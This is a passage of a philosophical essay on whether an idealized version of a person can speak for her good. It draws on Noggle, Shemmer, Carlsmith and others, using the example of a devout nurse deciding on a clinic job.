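- Mara next week, after reading the clinic's accounts and learning that it will close within a year.
- Mara next year, after people who hate her church have locked her in a house and drilled her until she hates it too.
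- Mara's sister, who has read the accounts. Mara has asked her to deal with the offer while she is away on a silent retreat.
- A stranger who knows everything about Mara and the clinic, and who wants churches to run short of staff.

Intuitively, Mara should go along with her corrected self and her sister, but the wishes of her brainwashed self and the stranger have no claim on her. Identity therefore seems to be neither sufficient for authority, since the brainwashed woman is numerically Mara, nor necessary for it, since the sister isn't.

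Shemmer's treatment of the petrol case suggests two things that the corrected Mara and the sister have in common. Both are acting on something Mara already wants, and she could check their evidence by reading the accounts. In the petrol case, the informed self knows that the man would rather not die, so it makes sense for him to want the man to put down the glass. The man could also check the evidence himself. Likewise, Mara wants steady work among people who share her faith, and a clinic that is about to close can't give her that.

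Someone might object that the brainwashing case is unfair because nobody would call it an idealization. The woman in the house has learned nothing important. Perhaps identity is enough for authority when the person is also fully informed and reasons well.

To test this, Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. He thinks of himself as an altruist, and he learns that it would do the same to him. After reading it, he would be the same man, better informed about what the novel says, and he would believe it had shown him a more compelling way to live. But as an altruist who hasn't read it, he can reasonably regard it as a kind of brainwashing. Shemmer's example is a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. Once converted, this self finds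 it desirable that the actual person convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual person to do so just because his informed self would like it.

If the stories are possible, then identity, full information and good reasoning together are not enough to make the counterpart's wishes count. A theorist could deny that the stories are possible, saying that anyone who really understood everything would see through the novel, or that full information leaves no room for optional conversions. But he would then be claiming that the facts alone determine what a fully informed person would value, and many people are drawn to desire-based theories because they doubt this.

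Mara gave her sister the authority to answer the offer and can take it back. The sister's refusal also doesn't make the job bad for Mara, since the job would be just as bad if the sister had accepted it. So the case shows that someone else can decide on Mara's behalf, or tell her what is good for her, which the friends never denied. They said that nobody else's wishes could *settle* what is good for her.

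A fission case gets closer to that claim. Imagine that the only way to find out what Mara would want after reading the accounts is to divide her evenly and show the accounts to both resulting women. Each wants Mara to turn down the job. By Parfit's criterion neither is Mara, because there are two of them. If only one had survived, she would have been Mara and would have had the same wish for the same reasons. It would be very strange if the wish settled what was good for Mara when the procedure left one survivor but not when it left two.

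The friends could insist that only the wish Mara herself would have had can settle anything, and that the two women merely show what that wish is. This saves the first premise but makes it much less useful as an objection, because a counterpart who wasn't Mara could still be a perfect guide to what is good for her.

They might answer that a highly idealized counterpart is unlike the two women because it fails to be Mara for a different reason. In the fission case, the existence of a twin prevents each woman from being Mara, though nothing of Mara's has been lost. The idealized counterpart, however, may keep hardly any of her old concerns. That difference is real, but it makes the loss of her concerns the problem, and that loss would matter just as much if the counterpart were still numerically Mara. Noggle says the same about a possible future in which he becomes a neo-Nazi. He grants that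 the neo-Nazi might be numerically the same physical being as himself, but says he couldn't identify with him whether or not a new person had come into existence.

The stranger's case supports this diagnosis. Suppose we replace his aims one at a time with Mara's, so that he stops caring about the staffing of churches in general and starts caring about her patients, her friends and her prayers. His wishes become a better guide to what is good for her with each change, but he never becomes Mara, because he has a different body and different parents.

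### Whose counterpart?

Identity still matters, because we need to know whose counterpart to consult. Noggle contrasts well-being with truth, which doesn't vary from person to person, whereas what makes you well off may not make me well off. So an account of Mara's good has to start by idealizing Mara's mind, not the pharmacist's, and it has to ask about Mara's life, including her health, job and friends. This requires us to be able to pick out the actual Mara, but not to show that her idealized counterpart is also Mara.

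Because the counterpart is developed from Mara, it may have a connection to her that the stranger lacks. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends a theory on which a person's reasons for action depend on the advice of a more rational version of her. According to Tubert, this model is tied so closely to the actual person's psychology that it can only produce reasons with an essential connection to her own motivation. If so, a counterpart that advises Mara in this way can't ignore her motivation and simply assign her its own projects.

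The right starting point doesn't guarantee that the result has any authority, though. Carlsmith imagines an owner deciding whether to have his dog, Fido, put down. We could in principle enhance Fido's mind until it had godlike knowledge, and the result would be Fido's idealized counterpart if anything was. Carlsmith finds it strange that the owner should therefore ask this former Fido what to do, and he wonders what would make the human case different. One possible answer is that Mara, unlike Fido, already asks what she would think if she knew more. This is close to Rosati's concession, since it bases the counterpart's authority on a concern that Mara has.

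### Does being the same person bring goodwill?

The counterpart might also have to be Mara because Railton's account seems to assume goodwill from the counterpart. Shemmer shows why the account needs this goodwill. Suppose the informed self wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the actual person. We would suspect the informed self of a perverse wish to see the actual person suffer, rather than conclude that hard work was good for him. The informed self's wishes are a guide to what is good for someone only if the informed self wishes that person well.

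But being the same person might not put the counterpart on Mara's side. People's concern for themselves is mostly about what will happen to them, and what happens to Mara at the clinic won't happen to her counterpart. Railton's question helps because even a counterpart that isn't especially kind has a selfish reason to want Mara's life to go well if it imagines having to live that life.

This may not work if the counterpart finds the prospect unbearable. crazy88 and co-author describe David Sobel's objection that an idealized self, having known a much better existence, might decide that its actual self would be better off dead. They compare this to how we might see our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might judge such a life by how much we had lost and overlook that it was still worth living. In a case like this, identifying with the actual person makes the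 advice worse. A kind stranger who had never been cleverer than Mara could look at her life without feeling that he had lost anything.

The counterpart may also be hostile to what it used to be. In one of Shemmer's examples, a gay man's informed self has tried a heterosexual relationship and is now disgusted by homosexuality. He doesn't want the actual man to marry a woman, because he knows that marriage wouldn't make the actual man better off as he is now. But he can't stand the actual man keeping his desires, and wants him at least to begin changing them. This informed self is very concerned about the actual man, but mostly because he wants to be rid of what he dislikes in him.

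One could add that the counterpart must be benevolent. Shemmer objects that this is circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which is what the account is supposed to define. He suggests requiring instead that the actual person could, in principle, reasonably accept the advice. That person needn't be able to understand the justification herself, as long as there could be someone she reasonably trusts who would understand it.

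This requirement gives different results for Mara depending on why her counterpart lost its faith. If it found a conclusive argument, someone Mara has good reason to trust, perhaps a learned priest, could in principle follow the argument and tell her it was sound. If the counterpart simply drifted into unbelief during its 1,000 years, the priest would have no argument to check, and she could reasonably ignore its wish that she give up her faith. Each result holds whether or not the counterpart is Mara.

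Shemmer uses ice cream to illustrate a problem with the requirement. Someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and her informed self has tasted vanilla and thinks it wonderful. Vanilla doesn't serve any aim the actual person already has. The informed self could say that she would enjoy it, but Shemmer thinks a desire-based theory can't appeal to pleasure here, since such theories are attractive partly because they are supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are. So the informed self has no justification to offer and can't recommend vanilla. Most of us would say that trying it might well be good for her, and Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or our intuitions about well-being. The same restriction would stop Mara's counterpart from recommending anything she would come to love but that serves none of her current aims.

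## How much can idealization change before it stops speaking for someone?

Mara's counterpart seems too limited if it can recommend only what already serves her aims, but it seems to be a stranger if it may have any aims at all. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999), Noggle looks for a limit between these extremes. He thinks idealization should correct a person's less central beliefs and desires and leave alone the ones that make her who she is.

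### From a wrench to an ideal observer

Noggle begins with the view that satisfying any desire makes someone better off, and then repairs it. Each repair makes the next one hard to refuse:

1. Someone wants a wrench only because he wrongly believes that it will do a certain job. Like the desire to drink the petrol, this one shouldn't count.
2. Cathy would love to have a cat but doesn't want one, because she wrongly believes that she is allergic. If a false belief can discredit a desire, it can also discredit the lack of one.
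3. Dave is lonely and would be much happier with a cat, but the idea has never crossed his mind. He has no false belief about cats. He just lacks information.
4. A man believes his friends when they tell him, truly, that opera would enrich his life. He still doesn't want to go, and wouldn't until he had heard some. He lacks experience, and perhaps some musical training as well.
5. Someone is too shy to enjoy being a comedian, or too impatient to enjoy being a parent. With a different character, he might find either life immensely rewarding.

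The last step requires a way to tell which character traits are the right ones. A belief is correct if it is true, but there is no similar test for traits. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for an M.B.A. We can't choose between these traits by asking which would give him the better life, because the theory is supposed to explain what makes a life better for him.

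Consulting all of them seems to be the only neutral approach. An *ideal observer* would consider every option from the point of view of every person Noggle could become, with every personality, education and ideology open to him. They include a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. Full information includes how each would experience the options, so the desires of both bear on what is good for Noggle now.

Noggle credits much of this argument to Rosati, who also doubts that such an observer is possible. As Norlin explains, choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't give anyone new tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means developing some sensibilities and stifling others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that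 the idea is hard to make sense of, not that it's impossible.

A defender of the ideal observer could say that the observer is just a vivid way of describing a set of corrected desires. Noggle replies that this changes nothing important, because his good would still depend partly on the desires of imaginary people quite unlike him.

### Can a theory use only actual desires?

A view without informed selves might seem simpler. On this view, someone is better off if she gets something she actually wants, or anything that amounts to getting it. For example, a cat would be good for Dave because he actually wants companionship and a cat would give him that.

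Noggle thinks that the second half of this formula reintroduces hypothetical desires. Someone who doesn't know that Venus is the morning star may want to see Venus and still be annoyed when a friend wakes her at dawn to look at the morning star. Similarly, Dave wants companionship without wanting a cat. Saying that the cat satisfies his desire means that he would be satisfied if he knew what a cat could do for him.

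Once we allow this, the same slippery slope reappears. Skiing would satisfy Jane's desire for fun if she tried it, and opera would satisfy a man's desire for good music if he had the training. In Noggle's most alarming example, someone wants a minor political career and would have one if he converted to an extreme racist ideology and rose through the Ku Klux Klan. The formula implies that this would make him better off. A theorist who sticks to actual desires therefore also needs to limit which changes count.

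### Integrity, core and periphery

Noggle uses integrity to set the limit on idealization. An imagined change preserves someone's integrity if and only if it preserves the concerns, attitudes and other mental states that constitute her self. Integrity is a psychological notion, concerning what her life is about and what is important to her. It differs from numerical identity because someone could remain the same human being through a change that destroyed her integrity, as Noggle would if he became a neo-Nazi. Noggle doesn't need to decide whether numerical identity reduces to integrity, as some philosophers may believe.

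To explain which mental states constitute the self, Noggle borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web with simple truths of logic and arithmetic near the centre. Noggle also places near the centre the convictions a person lives by, most commonly religious or political ones, because she uses them to interpret almost everything else she learns.

Desires form a similar web. A person builds much of her other motivation around her core desires, and she can't imagine losing one without imagining a change in who she is. Noggle thinks that some core desires, such as those for food, love, self-esteem, achievement and pleasure, are probably built into all of us. Others, such as a commitment to fairness or the project of raising a family, vary from person to person. Whims, passing moods and beliefs about what is in front of her are at the periphery, and they change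 all the time without changing the core.

Noggle argues that idealization may correct the periphery but must leave the core largely intact. He reasons that most peripheral desires serve core ones, often by way of beliefs about what leads to what, so correcting those beliefs brings a person's smaller desires closer to what she most deeply wants. Dave's counterpart wants a cat because Dave wants company, and we can establish this without consulting counterparts who are monks or neo-Nazis.

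The rule also makes the counterpart's wishes easier to predict. Noggle compares asking what he would want as a monk to asking what he would want after a lobotomy, because in both cases we don't know which parts of him would remain. If the core stays fixed, we can start from it, add true beliefs about the person's circumstances, and work out what the counterpart would want.

### The rule applied to Mara

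Mara has organized her friendships, her habits and perhaps her career around her faith, so it clearly belongs to the core. Under Noggle's rule, the counterpart who lost that faith during 1,000 years of reflection has no authority, and we should consult one who still believes but knows everything relevant about the clinic. That counterpart will want Mara to turn down the job if the clinic is about to close, or if it neglects its patients, assuming that caring for them is also one of her core concerns.

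Information about the religion itself is harder to classify. Suppose Mara's church values an old letter that is actually a forgery. Mara believes it is genuine but has never given it much thought, so her belief about it is peripheral. But if she learned the truth, she might wonder what else was false and end up losing her faith. Noggle says that influence runs *mostly* from the core to the periphery, which allows for cases like this.

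The idealization may correct Mara's belief about the letter if we go by where the belief is in the web, but not if we go by what the correction would do. The second answer fits Noggle's purpose better, because he wants us to ask about Mara's good from a perspective that she could occupy without losing her self. But it means that her counterpart must remain ignorant of a fact about her own religion. It also means that the more fragile someone's convictions are, the less her counterpart may know. A more confident believer's counterpart could know the same fact, because that believer's faith would survive it.

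Norlin suggests a different limit, where a person's informed self would know everything she is *capable* of knowing. This limit wouldn't protect Mara's faith, since she is capable of understanding that a letter is a forgery.

### A core that depends on a false belief

Suppose a man has spent 20 years trying to free his brother from prison, and mistakenly believes his brother is innocent. His job, friends and politics have all grown out of the campaign.

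If the man wanted a wrench because of a false belief, idealization would correct the belief. Here, the belief seems to be exempt because so much of his life depends on it, although that is also why the mistake has harmed him so much.

Noggle doesn't discuss a case quite like this, but his account suggests some ways to handle it. He says core desires are usually very general and people can satisfy them in many ways. Perhaps the man's core consists of loyalty to his family and a hatred of injustice, and his belief in his brother's innocence only connects these to the campaign. Idealization could then correct the belief, and his counterpart might want him to visit his brother instead of hiring another lawyer. This helps less with Mara, because Noggle counts religious convictions themselves as part of the core.

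Noggle could also point out that he uses "well-being" in a narrow sense, for how someone's life goes from her own point of view, and allows that there may be another, more objective kind of good. The campaign might be good for the man in the narrow sense and still be a waste of 20 years. But this doesn't explain why the wrench should be any different, since the man with the wrench might also be delighted with it until he tries to use it.

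A better answer distinguishes which desires count from whether they are satisfied. The man wants to free an innocent person. If he wins in court, he will free a guilty one, so he won't get what he wanted, even if he never finds out. A desire theorist can therefore say that the mistake makes his life go worse without altering his core. The same answer has an uncomfortable implication for Mara. If there is no God, nothing she does can satisfy her desire to serve God, and under Noggle's rule, her counterpart can't want her to replace that desire.

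### Randy and the kind of person to be

Rosati raised another problem for Noggle when she commented on his paper at a 1996 conference. She described a man, whom Noggle calls Randy, whose core commitment is to the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand. Randy has memorized Rand's book *The Virtue of Selfishness* and organized his life around her principles. He has trouble keeping friends because people find him rude and dogmatic, and he would very much like to be less isolated. Satisfying his core desires seems to be making him worse off.

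Noggle answers that Randy probably has two conflicting core values. Friendship and a life according to Rand would each be good for him, but he can't have both. Noggle finds this sad but not a fault in the theory, since there is no guarantee that a person can have every good at once.

If the conflict becomes bad enough, Randy may have to ask which value to give up. Noggle distinguishes this from an ordinary question about well-being by comparing it to games. Someone playing chess needs to know which moves are good in chess, not which would be good in checkers. But she can also ask which game to play, and she can't answer that from the rules of chess. Similarly, asking what is good for the person you are differs from asking what kind of person to be. Noggle thinks people typically answer the second question by turning to moral ideals or ideals of an admirable life. Someone deciding whether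 to be a complacent bigot or a reformer whose life is full of conflict may have good reason to become the reformer, even if she finds that she would have more well-being as the bigot.

Randy's question falls between the two because he can use most of his present values to decide what to do about the others. Noggle compares this to rebuilding a ship at sea, where the sailors stand on some planks while they replace others. Unlike Beaulieu, who includes a person's ideals in the account of her good, Noggle leaves many questions about ideals outside it.

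Noggle's answer depends on Randy's wanting friends. Suppose another follower of Rand is just as isolated but has never minded. He would be much happier if he gave up his principles, but he doesn't want to. It seems Noggle must say that the change wouldn't improve the man's well-being and would only make him a different kind of person.

A case in Hawkins's *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (2019) makes this harder to accept. Sharon is a painter with recurring major depression. She thinks it comes with her creativity, and she finds other people's lives shallow. A medicine would end the depression, but it would also change her personality so much that she would give up art as a career. She doesn't want to change like this, and she is right about what the medicine would do. But after taking it, she would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting, loving relationships, and look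 back on the medicine as an excellent choice.

Hawkins expects most readers to agree that taking it would be good *for Sharon*, although it would alter several of her core values. If so, Noggle can't treat her decision as only about what kind of person to be. Sharon's later approval doesn't prove much, since a brainwashed person may approve too. But she would also suffer less and have better relationships, which seems to be exactly what we mean by a life that goes better for the person living it.

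Noggle has a possible reply, because he thinks desires for love, achievement and pleasure are part of everyone's core. The depression frustrates all three, so Sharon may be in conflict with herself even though she doesn't feel torn as Randy does. This seems right about Sharon, but it makes Noggle's rule much weaker, because almost anyone's convictions sometimes get in the way of their love, achievement or pleasure. Mara's unbelieving counterpart could say that Mara would have more of all three outside the church. To resist this argument, Noggle would have to show that Mara's faith matters more to the structure of her self than these desires do, while Sharon's idea of herself as an artist matters less than they do.

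### Core desires against higher-order desires

A *higher-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish that he didn't want to smoke. Many philosophers of autonomy, including Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, have used such desires to explain which of our motives are truly our own. This suggests that idealization should give a person the desires she wants to have.

Carlsmith asks why higher-order desires should have this privilege. In one of his cases, Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Most people would imagine an idealized Harriet without the sadism. But her wish is also a desire, and it isn't obviously more important just because it is about the sadistic one.

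On Noggle's account, whether a desire speaks for someone depends on how central it is to them. Higher-order desires usually get their content from core values, so they are usually a good guide to who someone is. Harriet probably disapproves of her sadism because she cares about fairness or kindness, and much else in her life depends on those values. But if a higher-order desire conflicts with someone's core values, Noggle gives priority to the core values. He admits that defenders of the higher-order view will disagree, and he doesn't try to settle the disagreement in this paper.

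This gives an unpleasant result if we imagine Harriet differently. Suppose she chose her career to beat her rivals, picks friends who share her grudges, and feels most alive when someone she envies fails. For about an hour each year, after a sentimental film, she wishes she were kinder. Her malice is then part of her core, and her wish to be kinder is peripheral. Noggle accepts that a theory of well-being should allow evil people to flourish by satisfying evil desires, though he suggests that most evil people may be in conflict with some of their own good core desires.

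Mara might have a conflict of this sort. She may not want to believe anything just because her friends do. If this desire arises only after arguments with her sceptical colleague, it carries little weight against her faith. But if she has always tried to live by it, and chose nursing partly because hospitals test what they do, it is as central to her as her faith. She would then be in Randy's position, and a counterpart who left the church because of the evidence would still share one of her central values.

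### Where the core ends

Noggle concedes that there is probably no "bright line" between core and periphery. A person may also have several cores. Centrality may not be perfectly transitive either, so one concern could be more central than a second, and the second more central than a third, without the first being more central than the third.

He doesn't see this as fatal. He thinks that as we imagine deeper changes, questions about well-being gradually turn into questions about what kind of person to be. Mara's question about the clinic's accounts is plainly about her well-being. Whether she should become less dependent on her congregation's approval is a question partly about her well-being and partly about her character. Whether she should become an unbeliever is mostly a question about what kind of person to be.

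Hawkins is less satisfied with vagueness. She contrasts Sharon with Chloe, whose life is going fairly well when a scientist offers her "the magnificent alteration". It would erase all her beliefs, memories and values and give her the personality most likely to lead to a good life. Most people think Chloe shouldn't accept, even if the scientist is right about how well her new life would go. An adequate theory has to explain why a radical change is good for Sharon and bad for Chloe.

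Hawkins doesn't think that Chloe would cease to exist. She relies on a case from Bernard Williams, in which a captor says he will erase your mind, fill it with someone else's memories, and then torture whoever is left. It seems reasonable to fear the torture as well as the erasure, which suggests that you would still exist. So any objection about identity must concern Chloe's self in the psychological sense. But theories that explain the self by core values leave open how many of those values someone can lose before there is a new self. On all of them, the altered Chloe would be a new self, and Hawkins worries that Sharon might be one too.

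She prefers an explanation based on *transition costs*. After a radical change, a person may have to find new work, interests and friends, and her life will go badly until she does. This disruption is usually bad enough to make a smaller change the better choice. It is worthwhile for Sharon, who is young and whose depression is already damaging her work and relationships, but not for Chloe, who would be giving up a perfectly good life.

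This may explain when people should change, but not whose advice counts. Mara's counterpart is hypothetical, so nobody has to spend years making new friends when it changes. That burden becomes real only if the counterpart wants Mara to give up her own faith, and by then we already need to know whether its wishes have any authority.

### A cut-off or a gradual decline?

A counterpart might have full authority to speak for Mara as long as it keeps enough of her core concerns, and none otherwise. Or its authority might decline as it loses them, much as psychological connectedness comes in degrees.

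To compare these views, suppose Mara has ten core concerns of equal weight. Several possible counterparts keep different numbers of them, and each wants her to turn down the clinic job with a strength of 10. When we correct only Mara's peripheral mistakes, she wants to take the job with a strength of 6. On the threshold view, a counterpart's wish settles the matter if it keeps at least seven of the ten concerns, and otherwise Mara's own corrected preference does. On the degree view, a counterpart that keeps seven gets 70% of the weight and Mara's corrected preference gets 30%. A positive score in the table means that taking the job is good for her:

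| Core concerns kept | Threshold view | Degree view |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −10 | −8.4 |
| 7 | −10 | −5.2 |
| 6 | +6 | −3.6 |
| 4 | +6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +6 | +1.2 |
| 1 | +6 | +4.4 |

The two views disagree most about counterparts that keep much, but not all, of Mara's core. On the threshold view, the job is very bad if the counterpart keeps seven concerns but good if it keeps six. On the degree view, each lost concern changes the score by only 1.6. The verdict still switches between four concerns and three, but the case is so close by then that the switch hardly matters.

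A defender of the threshold could make it vague, so that counterparts near the line have no definite status. Vagueness isn't always a serious problem. As Carlsmith notes in a related discussion, some people really are bald, even though nobody can say exactly who is. But a vague threshold still gives complete authority to a counterpart just above the vague region and none to one just below it.

The degree view also has a problem. Authority is supposed to *settle* what is good for Mara, and it is hard to see how something could be 70% settled. Treating authority as a weight, as in the table, avoids this problem but requires measuring the strength of Mara's preferences and her counterpart's on the same scale, which may make no sense for two such different minds.

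Counting concerns causes trouble for both views. Suppose a counterpart keeps nine of the ten and has lost only Mara's faith. It has full authority on the threshold view and 90% of the weight on the degree view. Yet the clinic job appeals to Mara largely because of her faith, so this counterpart lacks the concern that matters most to the decision. Another counterpart might have lost her interest in music, her love of her home town and her ambition to write, and still be an excellent guide to whether she should take the job. A better test would be whether the counterpart still has the concerns that a decision involves. The counterpart without faith could then have authority on how the clinic treats its patients, but very little on whether Mara should want to pray with them.

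Noggle's position doesn't quite match either column. He thinks integrity comes in degrees but doesn't say that the counterpart's authority over a fixed question declines as integrity does. As the counterpart changes, its wishes bear less on what is good for Mara and more on who she might become.

Carlsmith is closer to the degree view, although he thinks the person chooses how much authority to give the idealized self. He imagines a civilization of ghosts that begins with a ghost version of himself and explores everything there is to know. He is strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts early on, but his confidence in their values begins to "fray" as they become more alien. There is no particular moment at which he stops listening.

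A reader who replied to the essay proposes moving towards an ideal by "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next", and Carlsmith calls this a reasonable version to have in mind. If we combine it with Noggle's rule, we have to decide whose core each step must preserve. Suppose each counterpart may correct only what is peripheral *for it*. Mara's faith could become a little less central at every step as other interests grew, until a later counterpart could drop it as a peripheral mistake. Every step would obey the rule, but the result would be the unbeliever that the rule was supposed to exclude. To prevent this, Noggle would have to measure every step against the actual Mara's core.

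### Dogs, ants and rocks

Besides asking about consulting a godlike version of Fido, the dog, Carlsmith asks what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. He compares the exercise to asking, "If I were an egg, would I be rotten?" We could imagine building a vast mind out of an ant by small improvements, or we could just pick a vast mind that vaguely resembles the ant. Either way, it seems strange to let that mind decide what the ant truly values. Carlsmith presents this as a hazy worry about the method rather than a precise objection.

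Noggle's account suggests why it seems strange. A rock has no concerns, so an informed mind could retain nothing of it, and any values in that mind would come from whoever imagined it. An ant presumably has a few simple drives. We could keep those fixed and add information about where the sugar is, but they would give a godlike mind guidance on almost none of the questions it could ask. A dog is a better candidate. Fido likes company, food and play, and avoids pain. An adviser who kept these concerns and understood veterinary medicine might be a good guide to whether he should live, though a vet who was fond of him might do just as well.

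On this view, being human has no special importance. People differ from dogs and ants because they have more concerns for an adviser to preserve, including some about learning and changing. But the same reasoning counts against galaxy Joe if he has kept as little of Carlsmith as the godlike Fido has of the dog.

We might try to avoid the problem by increasing someone's intelligence and leaving her values alone, but Carlsmith explains why this is harder for people than for a certain kind of machine. He imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a part of its design called the "utility function slot". We could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the slot still contained the same words. But then we wouldn't need an idealized Clippy to find out what Clippy values, because we could read the slot.

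He assumes that people have no such slot, though he allows that someone might dispute this. Their beliefs, values, habits and ways of thinking form "a jumbled, interconnected mess". Idealization is supposed to turn this mess into a coherent set of values, and according to idealizing subjectivism, a person's values are whatever set results. A theorist therefore can't begin by requiring that the process leave the person's values as they were.

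Noggle can accept part of this. He treats core concerns as part of the same web as everything else, and doesn't claim that the brain stores them separately. He needs only the weaker claim that some parts of the web are more stable and support more of the rest. This is plausible for small corrections. We can be fairly sure, for example, that Mara will still love her friends after she reads the clinic's accounts.

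It is much less clear what it would mean to keep that love fixed in a mind a million times more intelligent. Part of loving her friends is enjoying their conversation, being curious about their opinions and sometimes needing their help. Such a mind could predict everything they would say and would need nothing from them. If it still wished them well, we might call that the same love, or we might say that only one part of it had survived. We couldn't settle the question by inspecting the mind, because the love isn't stored in a separate part of it.

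Noggle's limit therefore works best when idealization is modest. If the counterpart keeps Mara's core and corrects her beliefs about how to serve it, it will mostly correct mistakes about means, like the one about the wrench. Carlsmith thinks most defenders of idealization want more, because they hope the counterpart will also resolve conflicts within a person. If two of Mara's core values conflict, Noggle can tell her to consult the rest of her core, as Randy does. But if the rest is evenly divided, she can't work out which value to keep by correcting the periphery.

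## When different routes produce different counterparts, which one speaks for the person?

If two of Mara's central values conflict and the rest of her mind favours neither, a counterpart that only corrects her factual mistakes will be as torn as she is. A counterpart that settles the conflict has to change some of her values, and values can change in more than one way. Imagine two ways in which Mara could lose her faith:

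- Over ten years she reads the history of her religion, argues about it with her priest and her colleagues, and slowly stops believing.
- A hypnotist gives her the same disbelief in one night, along with false memories of ten years' reading and argument.

Suppose the two resulting women think exactly alike. Both want the actual Mara to turn down the clinic job, and both give the same reasons. If a wish's authority depends only on the mind that has it, their wishes have equal authority. Yet most of us would listen to the woman who changed through reading and ignore the hypnotist's victim.

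The difference matters less if the women have a sound argument against the faith. The argument is just as sound when the hypnotist's victim gives it, and Mara can check it for herself. But if they just find that prayer no longer appeals to them, Mara has no argument to check, and the only evidence about whether to trust the feeling is how they came to have it.

Idealizing subjectivists, who think that a person's idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for her, have another reason to care about history. Carlsmith's definition in *On the limits of idealized values* refers to the attitudes someone would have if she had undergone some idealization procedure. If ten years of study is such a procedure and hypnosis isn't, the hypnosis victim's wishes match the ones that count, but only by luck. On this view, history affects authority because it determines which attitudes count. Idealizing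 subjectivists therefore need a way to tell good procedures from bad ones.

### Telling insight from manipulation

Someone who thinks values are facts independent of us can say that insight brings a person closer to them. A subjectivist can't say this, because on his view there is no truth about what is valuable for Mara until he has specified the procedure.

Carlsmith considers a test that doesn't need such a truth. Under this test, a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked for any conclusion. An orator who could convince you of anything fails, and so does the hypnotist, who could just as easily have made Mara a Buddhist.

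One problem with the test is that many ordinary attachments also fail it. As Carlsmith notes, people become attached to their own families and home towns, and would have become attached to others if they had been raised differently. If Mara would have been equally devout in another religion had her parents belonged to it, the test counts against her faith as well as against the hypnotist. The subjectivist also can't defend the test on the usual grounds that a method that can persuade people of anything is a poor guide to the truth.

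Some suspicious changes also pass the test. The novel that turns altruists into egoists works because of its content, so a different text wouldn't have the same effect. Carlsmith also imagines a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to think that bliss is the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are the same kind that come with travel, fine food or romantic love.

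Suppose you care about many things more than pleasure, and you learn that the machine would change your mind. It might distort your values, give you an addiction you would be glad to have, or show you how good the experience really is. We can't tell which of these it would do by pointing to the reward signals, since similar signals help explain why people value their marriages.

### Why the counterpart's approval proves so little

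People who have been through a change may recommend it only because it altered their desires. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula appears at midnight and gives someone a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire. The vampires this person has met all recommend it, including a trusted friend who used to find the thought of drinking blood disgusting. He tells her that she has to become a vampire to understand its value. But Paul raises the possibility that Dracula's kiss "twists their psychological desires". If it does, the vampires' agreement shows only that the kiss had this effect on all of them.

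The idealized counterpart's approval of its own history has the same weakness. It is easy to see how such approval comes about:

1. A process gives someone new values.
2. She now thinks that these values are worth pursuing.
3. Without the process, she would not have come to pursue them.
4. So she is glad that she went through it.

These steps work for almost any process and almost any values, which is why Carlsmith thinks self-approval is too easy to get. The egoist is grateful for the novel, and someone who became a monk after reading a different novel is grateful for that one.

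A counterpart's disapproval of its own history would be more informative. If the hypnotist left Mara's love of honesty in place and she later discovered the false memories, she might condemn what he did even if she still couldn't believe. A theorist could exclude every counterpart that condemns its own history, but this would leave the egoist, the monk and the contented vampire.

It may help to have others check the process. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for 1,000 years and take a step only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for 1,000 years. But he wonders why not use 100 copies, or a billion years, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. In practice, we can stop once a process seems good enough, but idealizing subjectivists can't, because they need a process whose results *determine* what is valuable. For any process they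 name, we can describe a more careful one that might have disagreed.

### Advice that somebody else could check

Shemmer requires that someone the actual person reasonably trusts could in principle see why the counterpart's advice is justified, so the counterpart's opinion of itself doesn't matter. Without such a justification, he thinks, the counterpart is imposing something on her rather than advising her. If it wanted her simply to find herself with a desire unconnected to anything she had wanted, planned or known, it would be wishing a "psychological rift" on her.

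Shemmer's religious convert fails this requirement. His information permitted him to convert but didn't require it. Nothing he knows would give the actual person a reason to convert, so he can't justifiably want her to.

The convert might answer that his experience of faith justifies his advice. Shemmer would reply, as he does about the vanilla ice cream, that an experience justifies advice only if it bears on something the actual person already wants or should want. Even then, somebody has to be able to verify it. Suppose the informed self says that eating a mango gives exactly the same delight as an ice cream the actual person loves. Nobody else can compare the two feelings, so the actual person cannot check the claim.

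Preferences based on experience are also unstable, because the informed self keeps having new experiences that may change what it wants. If its advice depended on those wants, the advice would have to change too. Shemmer concludes that stable advice has to rest on the actual person's preferences, or those she should have, together with publicly available information about how to satisfy them.

The hypnotist's victim fails the requirement unless she has an argument to offer. The egoist novel is harder to exclude. The altruist could ask a trusted friend to read it and judge whether it justifies egoism, but the novel would convert the friend, who would then say that it justifies egoism. The friend among the vampires is in the same position. To exclude such cases, we would have to add that the trusted person can assess the justification without first undergoing the change.

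The requirement also excludes some advice that seems good, as Shemmer shows with two examples. In one, a man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest Bond. The film is good, but watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a terrible time. A drama would have been better for him. But he wanted a good action film and this was one, so no information he could have had beforehand would have given him a reason to choose the drama.

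In the other example, a man hates homosexuals, but his informed self lost his prejudices after being stranded on an island with a gay man for two weeks. The informed self wants the actual man to lose his prejudices too, and most readers will think this would greatly improve the actual man's life. But the actual man would conclude that his informed self had been out of his mind, and that anyone who agreed with him was lying or perverse. On Shemmer's requirement, the informed self therefore can't reasonably want him to change.

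This second result seems worse to me than the first. A man who misses a better film has lost an evening, but the bigot's prejudice is hard to correct because it also determines whose word he has grounds to accept.

### Growing into a new value

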